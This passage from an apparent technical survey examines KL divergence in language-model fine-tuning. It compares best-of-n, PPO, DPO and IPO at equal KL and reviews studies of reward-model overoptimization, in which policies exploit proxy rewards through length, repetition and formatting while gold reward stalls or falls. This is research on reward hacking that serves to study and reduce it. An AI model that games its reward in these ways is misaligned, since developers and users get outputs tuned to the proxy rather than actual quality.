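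A total KL of 10 nats could mean a slight change at every token or a large change at a few. The tilted policy changes probabilities only where the choice of token affects reward. Let V be the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the base model could finish a partly written response. The tilted policy multiplies each next token's base probability by V after that token divided by V before it, which is the form Balasundaram and Rameshwar write out for their model. If the choice of token makes no difference to V, this ratio is 1 and the token's probability stays the same.

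Suppose the first token of a 100-token response gives the answer, A or B, and the other 99 don't affect the reward. Raising the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9 requires a KL of 0.37 nats. If training also adds 0.02 nats at each later token, the total rises to 2.35 nats, and 84% of it is excess. In a long response, changes too small to notice at any one token can add up to more KL than the change that produced the gain.

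Reinforcement learning on math problems seems to change few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with two versions rewarded for correct final answers. One was trained with SimpleRL and the other with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and looser limits on each update. On responses to problems from the 2024 AIME, a high-school math competition, the trained and original models had nearly identical next-token distributions at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and 83% for DAPO. The changes were largest on average near the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model changed far more positions.

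The team then tested whether these few changes accounted for the gain in accuracy. The original model wrote the responses, but the trained model chose the token wherever the two differed by more than a set amount. They also did the reverse, putting the original model's tokens into the trained model's responses. The table gives the results on the 2024 problems, counting only swaps that changed the token:

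| Training | Who writes the response | Tokens changed | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Original model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Original model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Changing a small share of the tokens was therefore enough to produce the whole gain, so any KL the trained models had at other positions was probably excess. On the 2025 problems, the original model with about 13 changed tokens per response scored slightly higher than the SimpleRL model (over 14% against 12.7%), though the competition has only 30 problems.

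The team measured these changes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL of each distribution from the midpoint between them. These measurements do not give each position's share of the KL. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, so it understates the largest changes, where KL could be several nats. But tiny changes can also add up, since 3,000 positions with 0.001 nats each would contribute 3 nats.

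At the positions that changed most, the trained model's most likely token was already among the original model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL. Such changes need only moderate KL. For example, always sampling a token that the original model sampled 20% of the time adds 1.6 nats.

Direct preference methods also seem to concentrate their changes early in a response. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, measured the KL between a DPO model and its base model at each token and found that it was highest at the start of a response and then fell. They also sampled only the first tokens, or only the tokens where the KL was above a threshold, from the DPO model and the rest from the base model. They report that these mixtures achieved a good balance of reward and KL. An early change can affect a whole response while adding little KL, because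 the base model continues from the new opening and its tokens add none. For example, once a response has begun as a refusal, the base model will usually finish it as one.

But a large change at an early token isn't always useful. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma4-31B on grade-school math problems. The pretrained model solved 70% of the problems when forced to start with its most probable first token and 55% when forced to start with its 20th most probable. The instruction-tuned model put nearly all its probability on one first token, yet it solved about the same number of problems whichever of its top 20 it had to start with. Concentrating probability on one opening therefore adds KL but hardly affects accuracy. It may still serve another purpose, such as a consistent format, and the comparison doesn't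 show which stage of training caused it.

Formatting can produce some of the largest differences between models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) searched for the tokens where two models' predictions differed most, as measured by KL adjusted for each model's uncertainty. Examples included whether to put single or double dollar signs around a formula and whether to start a Markdown heading. If the reward ignores formatting, KL at such tokens is excess, however concentrated it is. To tell excess KL from needed KL, a developer has to swap the tokens and measure the reward again, as the Qwen team did.

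## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning compared at equal KL

Best-of-n usually has little excess KL for the proxy it selects on, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning can have much more. We therefore expect best-of-n to gain more reward per nat. Gao and colleagues found that it did in their 2022 experiment, which began the dispute over equal-KL comparisons.

### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues used the setting of InstructGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to follow written instructions. Their policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6 billion. Gao and colleagues also trained two smaller proxies but excluded them because their accuracy was close to chance.

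Gao and colleagues made training data for the proxies by having a policy write pairs of responses to the same prompt and always labeling the response with the higher gold score as preferred. The labels therefore had none of the noise found in human judgments. They used 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons for training and the rest for testing. They then shifted the scores so that the base model averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

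"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tests best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats by the usual formula. For reinforcement learning, it uses PPO with mostly default settings and no KL penalty, and tracks the policy's KL and gold score during training.

In one of their examples, the 1.2-billion-parameter policy was asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Its best-of-10 response was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 under the 12-million-parameter proxy and 0.48 under the gold model. At n = 100 the winner was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was an explanation of potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge, so the gold model is plainly fallible too. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

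### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues wrote d for √KL and fitted one formula to the average gold reward of each method:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted numbers that differ between the methods, and β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. In both formulas, α scales a gain proportional to √KL, and β controls how quickly overoptimization reduces that gain.

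The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). It returns to the base model's level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd. It returns to the base model's level at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL, so it falls more gently after its peak.

To see what this means for a comparison at equal KL, take invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.24 for reinforcement learning:

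| KL (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 1.07 |

Which method does better at equal KL depends on the KL chosen for the comparison. Best-of-n is ahead at 4 nats, where it has reached its peak. Reinforcement learning keeps improving until about 20 nats and is ahead at 9.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve to the low-KL part of their data and checked it against the rest. This is a weaker test because they had already seen all the data when they chose the formula.

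The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold near d = 0, because −log d grows without limit as d shrinks, and so does the predicted gain per unit of √KL. If gold rewards are sub-Gaussian, no policy can gain more than σ√2 per unit. With the invented values above and σ = 1, the formula exceeds this cap only below about 0.001 nats, so the flaw barely affects a plot that runs to tens of nats. But the formula can't be used to estimate the gain from the first few training steps. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which has a finite slope at zero, but it extrapolated much worse. They also tried a power of d, which needed an extra fitted number and ended up close to the logarithm.

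Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards, and the fitted coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. A small fall in β can move the peak a long way. With α = 0.6, for example, lowering β from 0.24 to 0.20 moves the peak from a KL of 20 nats to 55 nats and raises the peak gold reward from 1.08 to 1.48. Policy size mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller policy's. Within one method, KL was a good guide to when overoptimization would begin.

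Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in gold reward to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary responses that longer is better, and keep rewarding extra words long after they stop helping. If the proxy differed from the gold reward only by independent, normally distributed noise, gold reward would never fall, because it would rise by a fixed share of each proxy gain.

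### Why reinforcement learning used more KL

In these experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach a given gold reward, and its gold reward began to fall at a much higher KL. Gao and colleagues attributed this to how each method searches. Best-of-n stays close to the base model, and its KL grows roughly as log n, so doubling n adds about 0.7 nats. Each PPO step starts from the policy produced by the previous one. Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps would take a run from 5 nats to about 20.

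This explains why a nat represents different amounts of optimization in the two methods, but it doesn't by itself explain why PPO gets less reward at the same KL. For Gaussian rewards, the tilted policy has a KL of σ²/(2β²), where β is now the penalty coefficient. If we raise 1/β in equal steps, this KL also grows with the square of the number of steps, even though the policy gets the highest possible reward at every KL. PPO can get less proxy reward than best-of-n at the same KL only if it has more excess KL.

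Errors in measuring KL are unlikely to account for the result, because the best-of-n formula can only overstate KL.

Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is an inadequate measure of the amount of optimization across methods, and noted that best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says comparisons between best-of-n and PPO are still valid in some contexts, because researchers can measure the KL of both. That is a fair reason to use KL to compare how far the two methods move from the same base model. It does not answer Gao and colleagues' objection, because being able to measure KL for both methods does not make it an adequate measure of how much each has optimized.

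### What a KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with KL penalties of several strengths, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, the penalized policies had higher proxy rewards than the unpenalized one. Theory predicts this, because the penalty discourages changes that add KL without adding proxy reward. But gold reward depended only on the policy's KL, whatever the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping training early.

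With the KL penalty, PPO reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL, but the same gold reward. By the usual reading of a reward-KL plot, the penalized run would look better, even though the penalty had only widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. For this reason, Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of all their other runs.

Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, and said they had seen some evidence of this. PPO's limit on each update also slows the growth of KL from the base model. The researchers did not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Their finding therefore applies to one implementation of PPO, and the penalty might increase gold reward in another.

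### Two follow-ups in 2023

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. In many runs they flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among people. With both methods, gold reward again rose and then fell, and more preference data delayed or reduced the fall. Without label noise, overoptimization by best-of-n was hard to see even at n = 12,500. Scoring that many responses for 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU hours.

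Coste and colleagues' plots don't show reliably how much more KL PPO uses than best-of-n. Best-of-n stops at 8.4 nats by the usual formula, while the PPO curves run to 150 and sometimes beyond. But they estimated PPO's KL with the k2 estimator, which is badly biased at large KL. If they applied it to whole responses and the log ratios were roughly normal, a plotted 150 would correspond to a true KL of about 16 nats. If they applied it token by token and added up the results, the true value would be much closer to 150. PPO's KL may therefore have been about twice that of best-of-n or closer to eighteen times. Coste and colleagues say that the two scales differ, partly because of how KL was calculated.

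The two methods also produced different kinds of responses. With a single proxy, PPO's answers became long and repetitive. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy named the right one and then kept repeating that it was a major hub for a variety of airlines. Best-of-n gave short answers, some of them wrong or garbled. It can only return one of the base model's n samples, whereas PPO can reinforce a pattern until it fills the whole response.

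Coste and colleagues also found that, with a single proxy and noisy labels, preventing overoptimization required a KL penalty coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. When they trained five proxies and used the lowest of the five scores, or penalized disagreement among them, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered the gold reward. Improving the proxy thus helped more than strengthening the penalty, which mostly limited how far the policy was optimized. This fits Gao and colleagues' view that the penalty acts like early stopping.

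Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, objected to the way Coste and colleagues drew their PPO curves, which used the common shortcut of training once and plotting reward and KL as training proceeds. A policy halfway through a run may not have the highest reward available at its KL, and longer training might find a better one. Eisenstein and colleagues instead trained a separate policy for each penalty coefficient, each for 20,000 steps, roughly enough to converge.

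Gao and colleagues' penalty result partly supports this objection. The penalized runs had higher proxy rewards at the same KL, so points along an unpenalized run do understate the proxy reward PPO can reach at a given KL. The gold curve stayed the same, however, so in that setup using those points did not distort conclusions about gold reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data instead of labels from a gold model. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model trained on the same data. PPO reached much higher KLs than best-of-n, which they ran only up to n = 64 for summaries, or 3.2 nats. The larger model's scores for summaries, using a single proxy, were:

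| Proxy size | Best-of-64 | PPO, best penalty | PPO, weakest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.24 | −0.40 | −1.78 |
| 770 million | 0.28 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 3 billion | 0.59 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

With the smallest proxy, PPO scored below best-of-64 at all five penalties tested, so it could not have matched best-of-64 at equal KL either. With the two larger proxies, PPO scored far above best-of-64, but by moving much farther from the base model. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on proxy quality as well as KL. On a second task, helpful dialogue, PPO beat best-of-32 even with the smallest proxy, provided the penalty was strong enough. PPO scored 1.43 with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 and −0.35 with 0.025, while best-of-32 scored 0.60.

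The larger reward model probably shared some of the proxies' errors because it was trained on the same data. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model to judge the responses, they found more overoptimization by PPO, whose win rates fell as KL rose.

### Newer models and algorithms

The most direct recent evidence on reward at equal KL is from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who compared several methods with the best possible reward-KL curve on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-n came close to the curve on both tasks, while PPO and GRPO fell well short. This supports Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning gains less reward at a given KL, and extends it to GRPO, which did not exist in 2022. But each PPO or GRPO point was a checkpoint from a training run, so Eisenstein and colleagues' objection applies, and longer training under a suitable penalty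 might close part of the gap. The plots also leave out the heavy optimization where reinforcement learning is most often used, because they stop at the largest KL for which the best curve could be estimated from samples.

KL may be a fairer basis for comparing one reinforcement learning algorithm with another. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared PPO with KLQ, which learns to predict the penalized reward that follows each choice of token. Across a range of penalties, the two produced very similar curves of reward against KL for both summaries and dialogue, and most of the differences looked like noise. These rewards came from the reward model used in training, so the two algorithms might still differ on gold reward.

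The choice of reward model can affect how best-of-n compares with reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, yet can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while policy gradients also depend on the differences between them. A reward model that ranks perfectly may still give most of the policy's current responses nearly the same score, which leaves little to learn from. When an experiment uses the same reward model for both methods, each may therefore have done better with a different reward model.

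Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested overoptimization with policies and proxies of 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen and Llama families. Their gold reward was the average score of two reward models of about 8 billion parameters each. They trained the policies with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt, and set the KL penalty coefficient to 0.005. Over 600 steps, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward leveled off. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain had no matching gain in gold reward, depending on the pairing of policy and proxy, but the gold reward was never more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak.

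Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty. In an exploratory run with a penalty coefficient of 0.001, gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05. This is roughly what Gao and colleagues' account predicts, because if gold reward depends only on KL, it should stop changing when the penalty stops KL from growing. The fall that Gao and colleagues saw in 2022 came from runs in which nothing limited KL.

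In the newer study, when reinforcement learning trained a Qwen policy against a Qwen proxy, structured formatting accounted for 35% of the unmatched proxy gain at step 600, though its contribution had been slightly negative at step 100. In best-of-n, with n up to 256 and a KL of at most 4.5 nats, formatting accounted for none of it. The proxy rewarded formatting throughout, but selecting among the base model's responses did little to exploit this, while training amplified the effect step by step. In another pairing, the average response grew from 218 to 847 tokens. Wang and colleagues tracked reinforcement learning by training step and best-of-n by n, so they did not test whether these differences would remain at equal KL.

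Researchers have also tested a prediction that treats √KL as a distance that adds up over several rounds of training. Suppose a developer trains in k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k, and collects fresh comparisons for a new proxy before each round. If α and β stay the same, Gao and colleagues' formula gives a final gold reward of

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Each doubling of the number of rounds should then add βd log 2. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations with a gold reward model that overoptimization shrank from round to round, but that the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Gao and colleagues had expected their formula to fail at some number of rounds, which seems to be small in these simulations.

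### How much KL the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 preference comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but they found no simple formula relating α and β to the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues concluded that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL.

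Their argument starts from a simplified model in which each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt. The data say nothing about any other response. Since the best of N normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log N) above average, the policy's gain is at most

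σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first term in the minimum is the familiar cap on reward at a given KL. The second means that moving farther from the base model cannot help past a certain KL, because the data are insufficient to identify better responses. Aouad and colleagues also constructed datasets and policies that come within a factor of about √2 of this limit when K and the amount of data are large. If p = 1, the second term is 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit on the gain by only 37%.

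Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M by training proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. They recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached at any strength of optimization. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks for best-of-n and 99.1% for the tilted policy. A line in √M explained about 80%.

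The square root is less certain. A line in log M fit almost as well for the smallest proxy, explaining 99.0% of the variation for best-of-n, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. √(log M) fit clearly better only for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered just two prompts. Part of the benefit of more data may therefore have come from a wider range of prompts. Because they fitted only the peaks, these tests provide little evidence about how gold reward depends on K before or after the peak.

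The agreement between best-of-n and tilting may not extend to reinforcement learning, because Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. They approximated the tilted policy by reweighting the same 8,192 responses that best-of-n chose from. Both methods could therefore return only responses the base model had already generated, and neither could gradually reinforce a behavior over thousands of steps as PPO does. Theory also predicts that the two will nearly coincide when there are many improbable responses. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training to future work, so it remains open whether a trained policy's gold reward peaks at a KL near log M or many nats higher, because training also makes changes that don't affect the reward.

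## Direct preference methods compared at equal KL

Developers can limit KL in best-of-n through their choice of n, and in PPO they can penalize it or steer it toward a target. In DPO and similar methods, they choose β, train on a fixed set of pairs, and find out the resulting KL only by sampling responses from the trained policy.

### Why β does not set the KL

DPO, IPO and SLiC are the direct preference methods that researchers have compared most often. Each has a loss that depends on a single quantity, ρ, which is the log density ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one:

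DPO: −log σ(βρ)

IPO: (βρ − 1)²

SLiC: max(0, 1 − βρ)

If all the labels for a pair agree, the DPO loss keeps falling as ρ grows, for any β. The IPO loss is lowest at ρ = 1/β, and the SLiC loss is zero at that value and above. None of the three losses depends on the probabilities the policy assigns to responses outside the pairs.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, show the consequence with three possible responses to one prompt. The data contain two comparisons with conflicting labels, one preferring y₁ to y₂ and the other preferring y₂ to y₁. The response y₃ never appears. The average DPO loss is

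−½ log σ(βρ) − ½ log σ(−βρ),

which is lowest at ρ = 0 for every β. If the base model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, then any policy that also gives them equal probability reaches this minimum. It can split all its probability between y₁ and y₂, or it can write y₃ almost every time. Suppose the base model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10:

| Probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃ | DPO loss | KL (nats) |
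|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 (base model) | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.693 | 0.11 |
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.693 | 0.75 |
| almost 0, almost 0, almost 1 | 0.693 | 2.30 |

If the base probability of y₃ were one in a million, the last policy would have a KL of 13.8 nats. The data contain no evidence about whether y₃ is good.

This can also happen when the labels don't cancel out. With the same base model, if labelers prefer y₁ to y₂ 73% of the time and β is 0.455, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy generates y₁ nine times as often as y₂. A policy with probabilities of 0.81, 0.09 and 0.10 for y₁, y₂ and y₃ meets this condition with a KL of 0.33 nats. So does a policy with probabilities of 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90, whose KL is 1.79 nats, although it generates the preferred response far less often than the base model did. The IPO and SLiC losses are also equal for the two policies, because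 ρ is the same for both. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would distinguish them, because the second policy would keep generating y₃ and being penalized for it.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that when such freedom exists, infinitely many policies minimize the loss while giving probability to responses outside the data. Training starts from the base model and moves in small steps, so it won't end at an arbitrary one of these policies. But in a small experiment, the researchers trained a recurrent network to choose paths through a tree, first on three demonstrations and then on one preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths that appeared in neither the demonstrations nor the pair.

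β does restrain the policy on the pairs themselves. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, expanded the losses for policies close to the base model. For DPO the result is

loss ≈ log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8.

The middle term favors the preferred response, and the squared term keeps the policy near the base model. A squared term like this has the same gradient as a KL penalty, up to a constant factor, if the current policy generated both responses. The k2 estimator works as a penalty for the same reason. In a direct method, the responses come from a fixed dataset, so the squared term has less influence on the policy's outputs as the policy moves away from that data.

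Tang and colleagues tracked KL and the average of ρ²/2, which training controls, while training a summarization model with IPO. Where the two were most closely related, the average ranged from about 0.03 to 3 and KL from about 0.3 to 32 nats, so a small absolute change in the average went with a change about ten times as large in KL. The relationship was much looser when β was small.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

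Although β controls KL only loosely, KL predicts performance fairly well among direct methods trained on the same preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons. They ran DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. They saw the same pattern when they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's dialogue data.

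Many runs that reached a high KL performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as KL kept rising. That was only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still increasing for the first 150. The checkpoints were too far apart to locate the peak exactly, but training for the full pass would have gone well beyond it.

The smallest model reached much higher KLs than the larger ones at the same β, and its performance began to fall almost immediately. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. IPO ended at lower KLs, so it may look safer at equal β only because it stopped earlier on a similar curve.

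Experiments by Tang and colleagues support that explanation. They trained summarization models with six losses, including DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC, and had an 11-billion-parameter preference model judge a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. Win rate peaked at a similar level and a similar KL for each loss, although the best β was about 1 for IPO and about 10 for most of the others. For each loss, checkpoints from runs with different β fell on one curve of win rate against KL, so a short run with a small β could match a longer run with a larger β on both measures. Within this family of methods, KL is therefore a better indicator of how close a policy is to overoptimization than β or the number of steps.

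Rafailov and colleagues also fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning to their own results, using win rate in place of gold reward. The typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore favor √KL over KL as the horizontal axis, but they don't show that direct methods decline in the same way as reinforcement learning. With 256 prompts, each win rate also has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

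A second set of plots uses forward KL. Preferred responses often become less likely during training with direct methods, which seems to contradict the aim of the loss. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if the base model was fine-tuned on preferred responses, those responses resemble its own. Their average log density ratio is then approximately minus the forward KL, so it must fall below zero as the policy moves away from the base model. The win rate again rose and then fell when plotted against the square root of this estimate of forward KL. The drop in the probability of preferred responses also accompanied the improvement before the peak, so it is not in itself a sign of harm.

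The estimate is only as good as the match between the base model and the preferred responses. In general, it equals

KL(preferred ‖ policy) − KL(preferred ‖ base model),

where "preferred" is the distribution of preferred responses in the data. In the example where labelers choose y₁ 73% of the time, the policy with probabilities of 0.81, 0.09 and 0.10 has a forward KL of 0.46 nats, but the estimate is only 0.005. For the policy that mostly writes y₃, the estimate is 2.20 nats and the true value is 2.22. The method can thus miss a policy's movement toward preferred responses while detecting its movement away from both responses in the pair.

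Policies at the same KL may also have changed in different ways. Rafailov and colleagues found that response length explained more of the variation in the log density ratio in smaller models and in policies with lower KLs. Adding a length penalty to DPO changed the curve of win rate against KL for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but the win rate still fell at high KL.

### DPO and PPO on movie reviews

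The 2023 paper that introduced DPO compared it with PPO at equal KL. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue the openings of movie reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier chose the more positive continuation in each pair, and its score also served as the true reward in the evaluation. They ran DPO with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and PPO with target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats. Including the other methods they tested, they did 22 runs and measured reward and KL every 100 steps. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL, and it also did better than a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly.

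This comparison counts a higher KL against a method. Rafailov and colleagues argue that a slightly higher reward isn't necessarily worth it if it comes with a much higher KL. All the methods shared a base model, a reward and a way of measuring KL, so the plot shows which policies got more reward at the same KL.

The reason for DPO's lead is less clear. The tilted policy for the classifier's score has the highest possible reward at each KL, and PPO with access to that score was optimizing toward this policy. DPO was trained only on which of two continuations scored higher, so it could beat PPO only because PPO fell short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues had seen a similar shortfall on a sentiment task in 2019, and longer training removed most of it.

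The target KLs may have contributed. Suppose the classifier scores positive continuations near 1 and negative ones near 0. If the base model continues an opening positively half the time, a policy that always does so needs a KL of only 0.69 nats. If the base model does so 10% of the time, the policy needs 2.3 nats. A controller that weakens the penalty until KL reaches 6 or 12 nats therefore lets PPO make many changes that can hardly raise the reward.

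Rafailov and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal KL on their other tasks. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's output beat the human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, both at a temperature of zero. This is evidence that DPO can produce better summaries, but not that it produces more improvement per nat of KL.

### Online and offline training with the same loss

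A year later, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They compared offline and online training, using IPO for both and varying only the source of the responses. In offline training, the responses come from a fixed dataset. In online training, the current policy generates two new responses to each prompt, and a proxy preference model picks the winner.

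The experiments used four public datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chat Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. An 11-billion-parameter gold preference model relabeled all the response pairs. Offline IPO trained directly on these pairs. For online IPO, a 770-million-parameter proxy was trained on the same pairs and then used to judge the policy's new responses, so both methods started from the same preference information. The policies also had 770 million parameters. To evaluate them, the gold model compared their responses with those of a strong fixed policy on 2,048 prompts.

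Tang and colleagues estimated KL from 256 prompts with the Rao-Blackwellized method, so estimator noise is unlikely to explain a large gap. On all four datasets, the win rate rose and then fell with KL for both methods. Online training generally had a higher win rate at equal KL, and its peak was also higher. The difference in peaks was largest for summarization and helpfulness.

The squared term in the IPO loss gives one reason to expect this result. In online training, the policy has just written the responses, so the term acts much like a KL penalty and discourages movement that doesn't help win comparisons, whereas in offline training the term restrains the policy only on old pairs. The online policy may also have done better because it learned from a more accurate classifier. The proxy preference model classified 70% to 90% of its training pairs correctly, while the offline policies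 peaked at about 70% when used as classifiers. An equal-KL plot cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

Tang and colleagues tested several other explanations. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the order and trained offline on them. If online training did better only because it saw a wider range of responses, this should have closed the gap. It helped very little, except on the Chat Arena data. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses apparently need to come from a policy close to the current one, but not necessarily from the current one itself.

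Training on better responses did not help either. When both responses in each pair came from a fully trained online policy, offline training barely improved on the base model. Training worked better when at least one response came from the base model. This fits the three-response example, because changing the relative probability of two responses the policy almost never writes has little direct effect on its output.

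The gap also persisted on most datasets when they replaced IPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the winner of each pair, though it disappeared on Chat Arena. It narrowed only slowly when they used larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

The two studies have little in common apart from the horizontal axis:

| | 2023 comparison | 2024 comparison |
|---|---|---|
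| Task | Positive movie reviews | Summaries and dialogue |
| Offline method | DPO | IPO |
| Online method | PPO | IPO |
| Vertical axis | Average classifier score | Win rate judged by a gold preference model |
| Settings tried | Four for DPO, four for each version of PPO | Up to 18 offline, one online |
| Higher at equal KL | Offline | Online |

The choice of online method probably matters most. PPO differs from DPO in its loss, its use of a separate reward, its learned estimate of future reward and the source of its responses. A poorly optimized PPO policy can lose to DPO even if training on fresh responses helps. Tang and colleagues removed most of these differences by using IPO for both online and offline training. They left PPO out partly because it is unclear how to run it on a fixed dataset. Their result is therefore better evidence about online sampling than the 2023 result, which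 compares two particular algorithms.

The tasks also differ in how far a policy has to move. A base model trained on movie reviews already writes many positive ones, so a fixed set of its continuations contains plenty of examples of what the final policy should write. Good summaries and helpful answers may be rarer in the fixed data. Labels on the policy's new responses become more useful as it moves toward them.

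The 2023 comparison used the same classifier to label the pairs and to measure success. PPO with direct access to the classifier's scores had no gap between proxy and gold reward, so that part of the comparison tested only optimization. In the 2024 comparison, both methods learned from limited data and a separate gold model scored them, so a method could also score worse because it generalized badly. The vertical axes also differ, which matters because average reward and win rate can rank the same policies differently at equal KL, as the comparison of best-of-20 with the tilted policy showed.

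Both studies pooled checkpoints from many points in training. A reader tends to look at the upper edge of a plot of these checkpoints, which rises as researchers try more settings. With 2,048 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the best of 18 equally good policies would look about 2 points better than it is. This selection effect favored offline training in the 2024 study, but offline training still did worse. Tang and colleagues took the online setting partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively for summarization, which gave online training an advantage too. They did not tune it for the other three datasets, where online training also did better.

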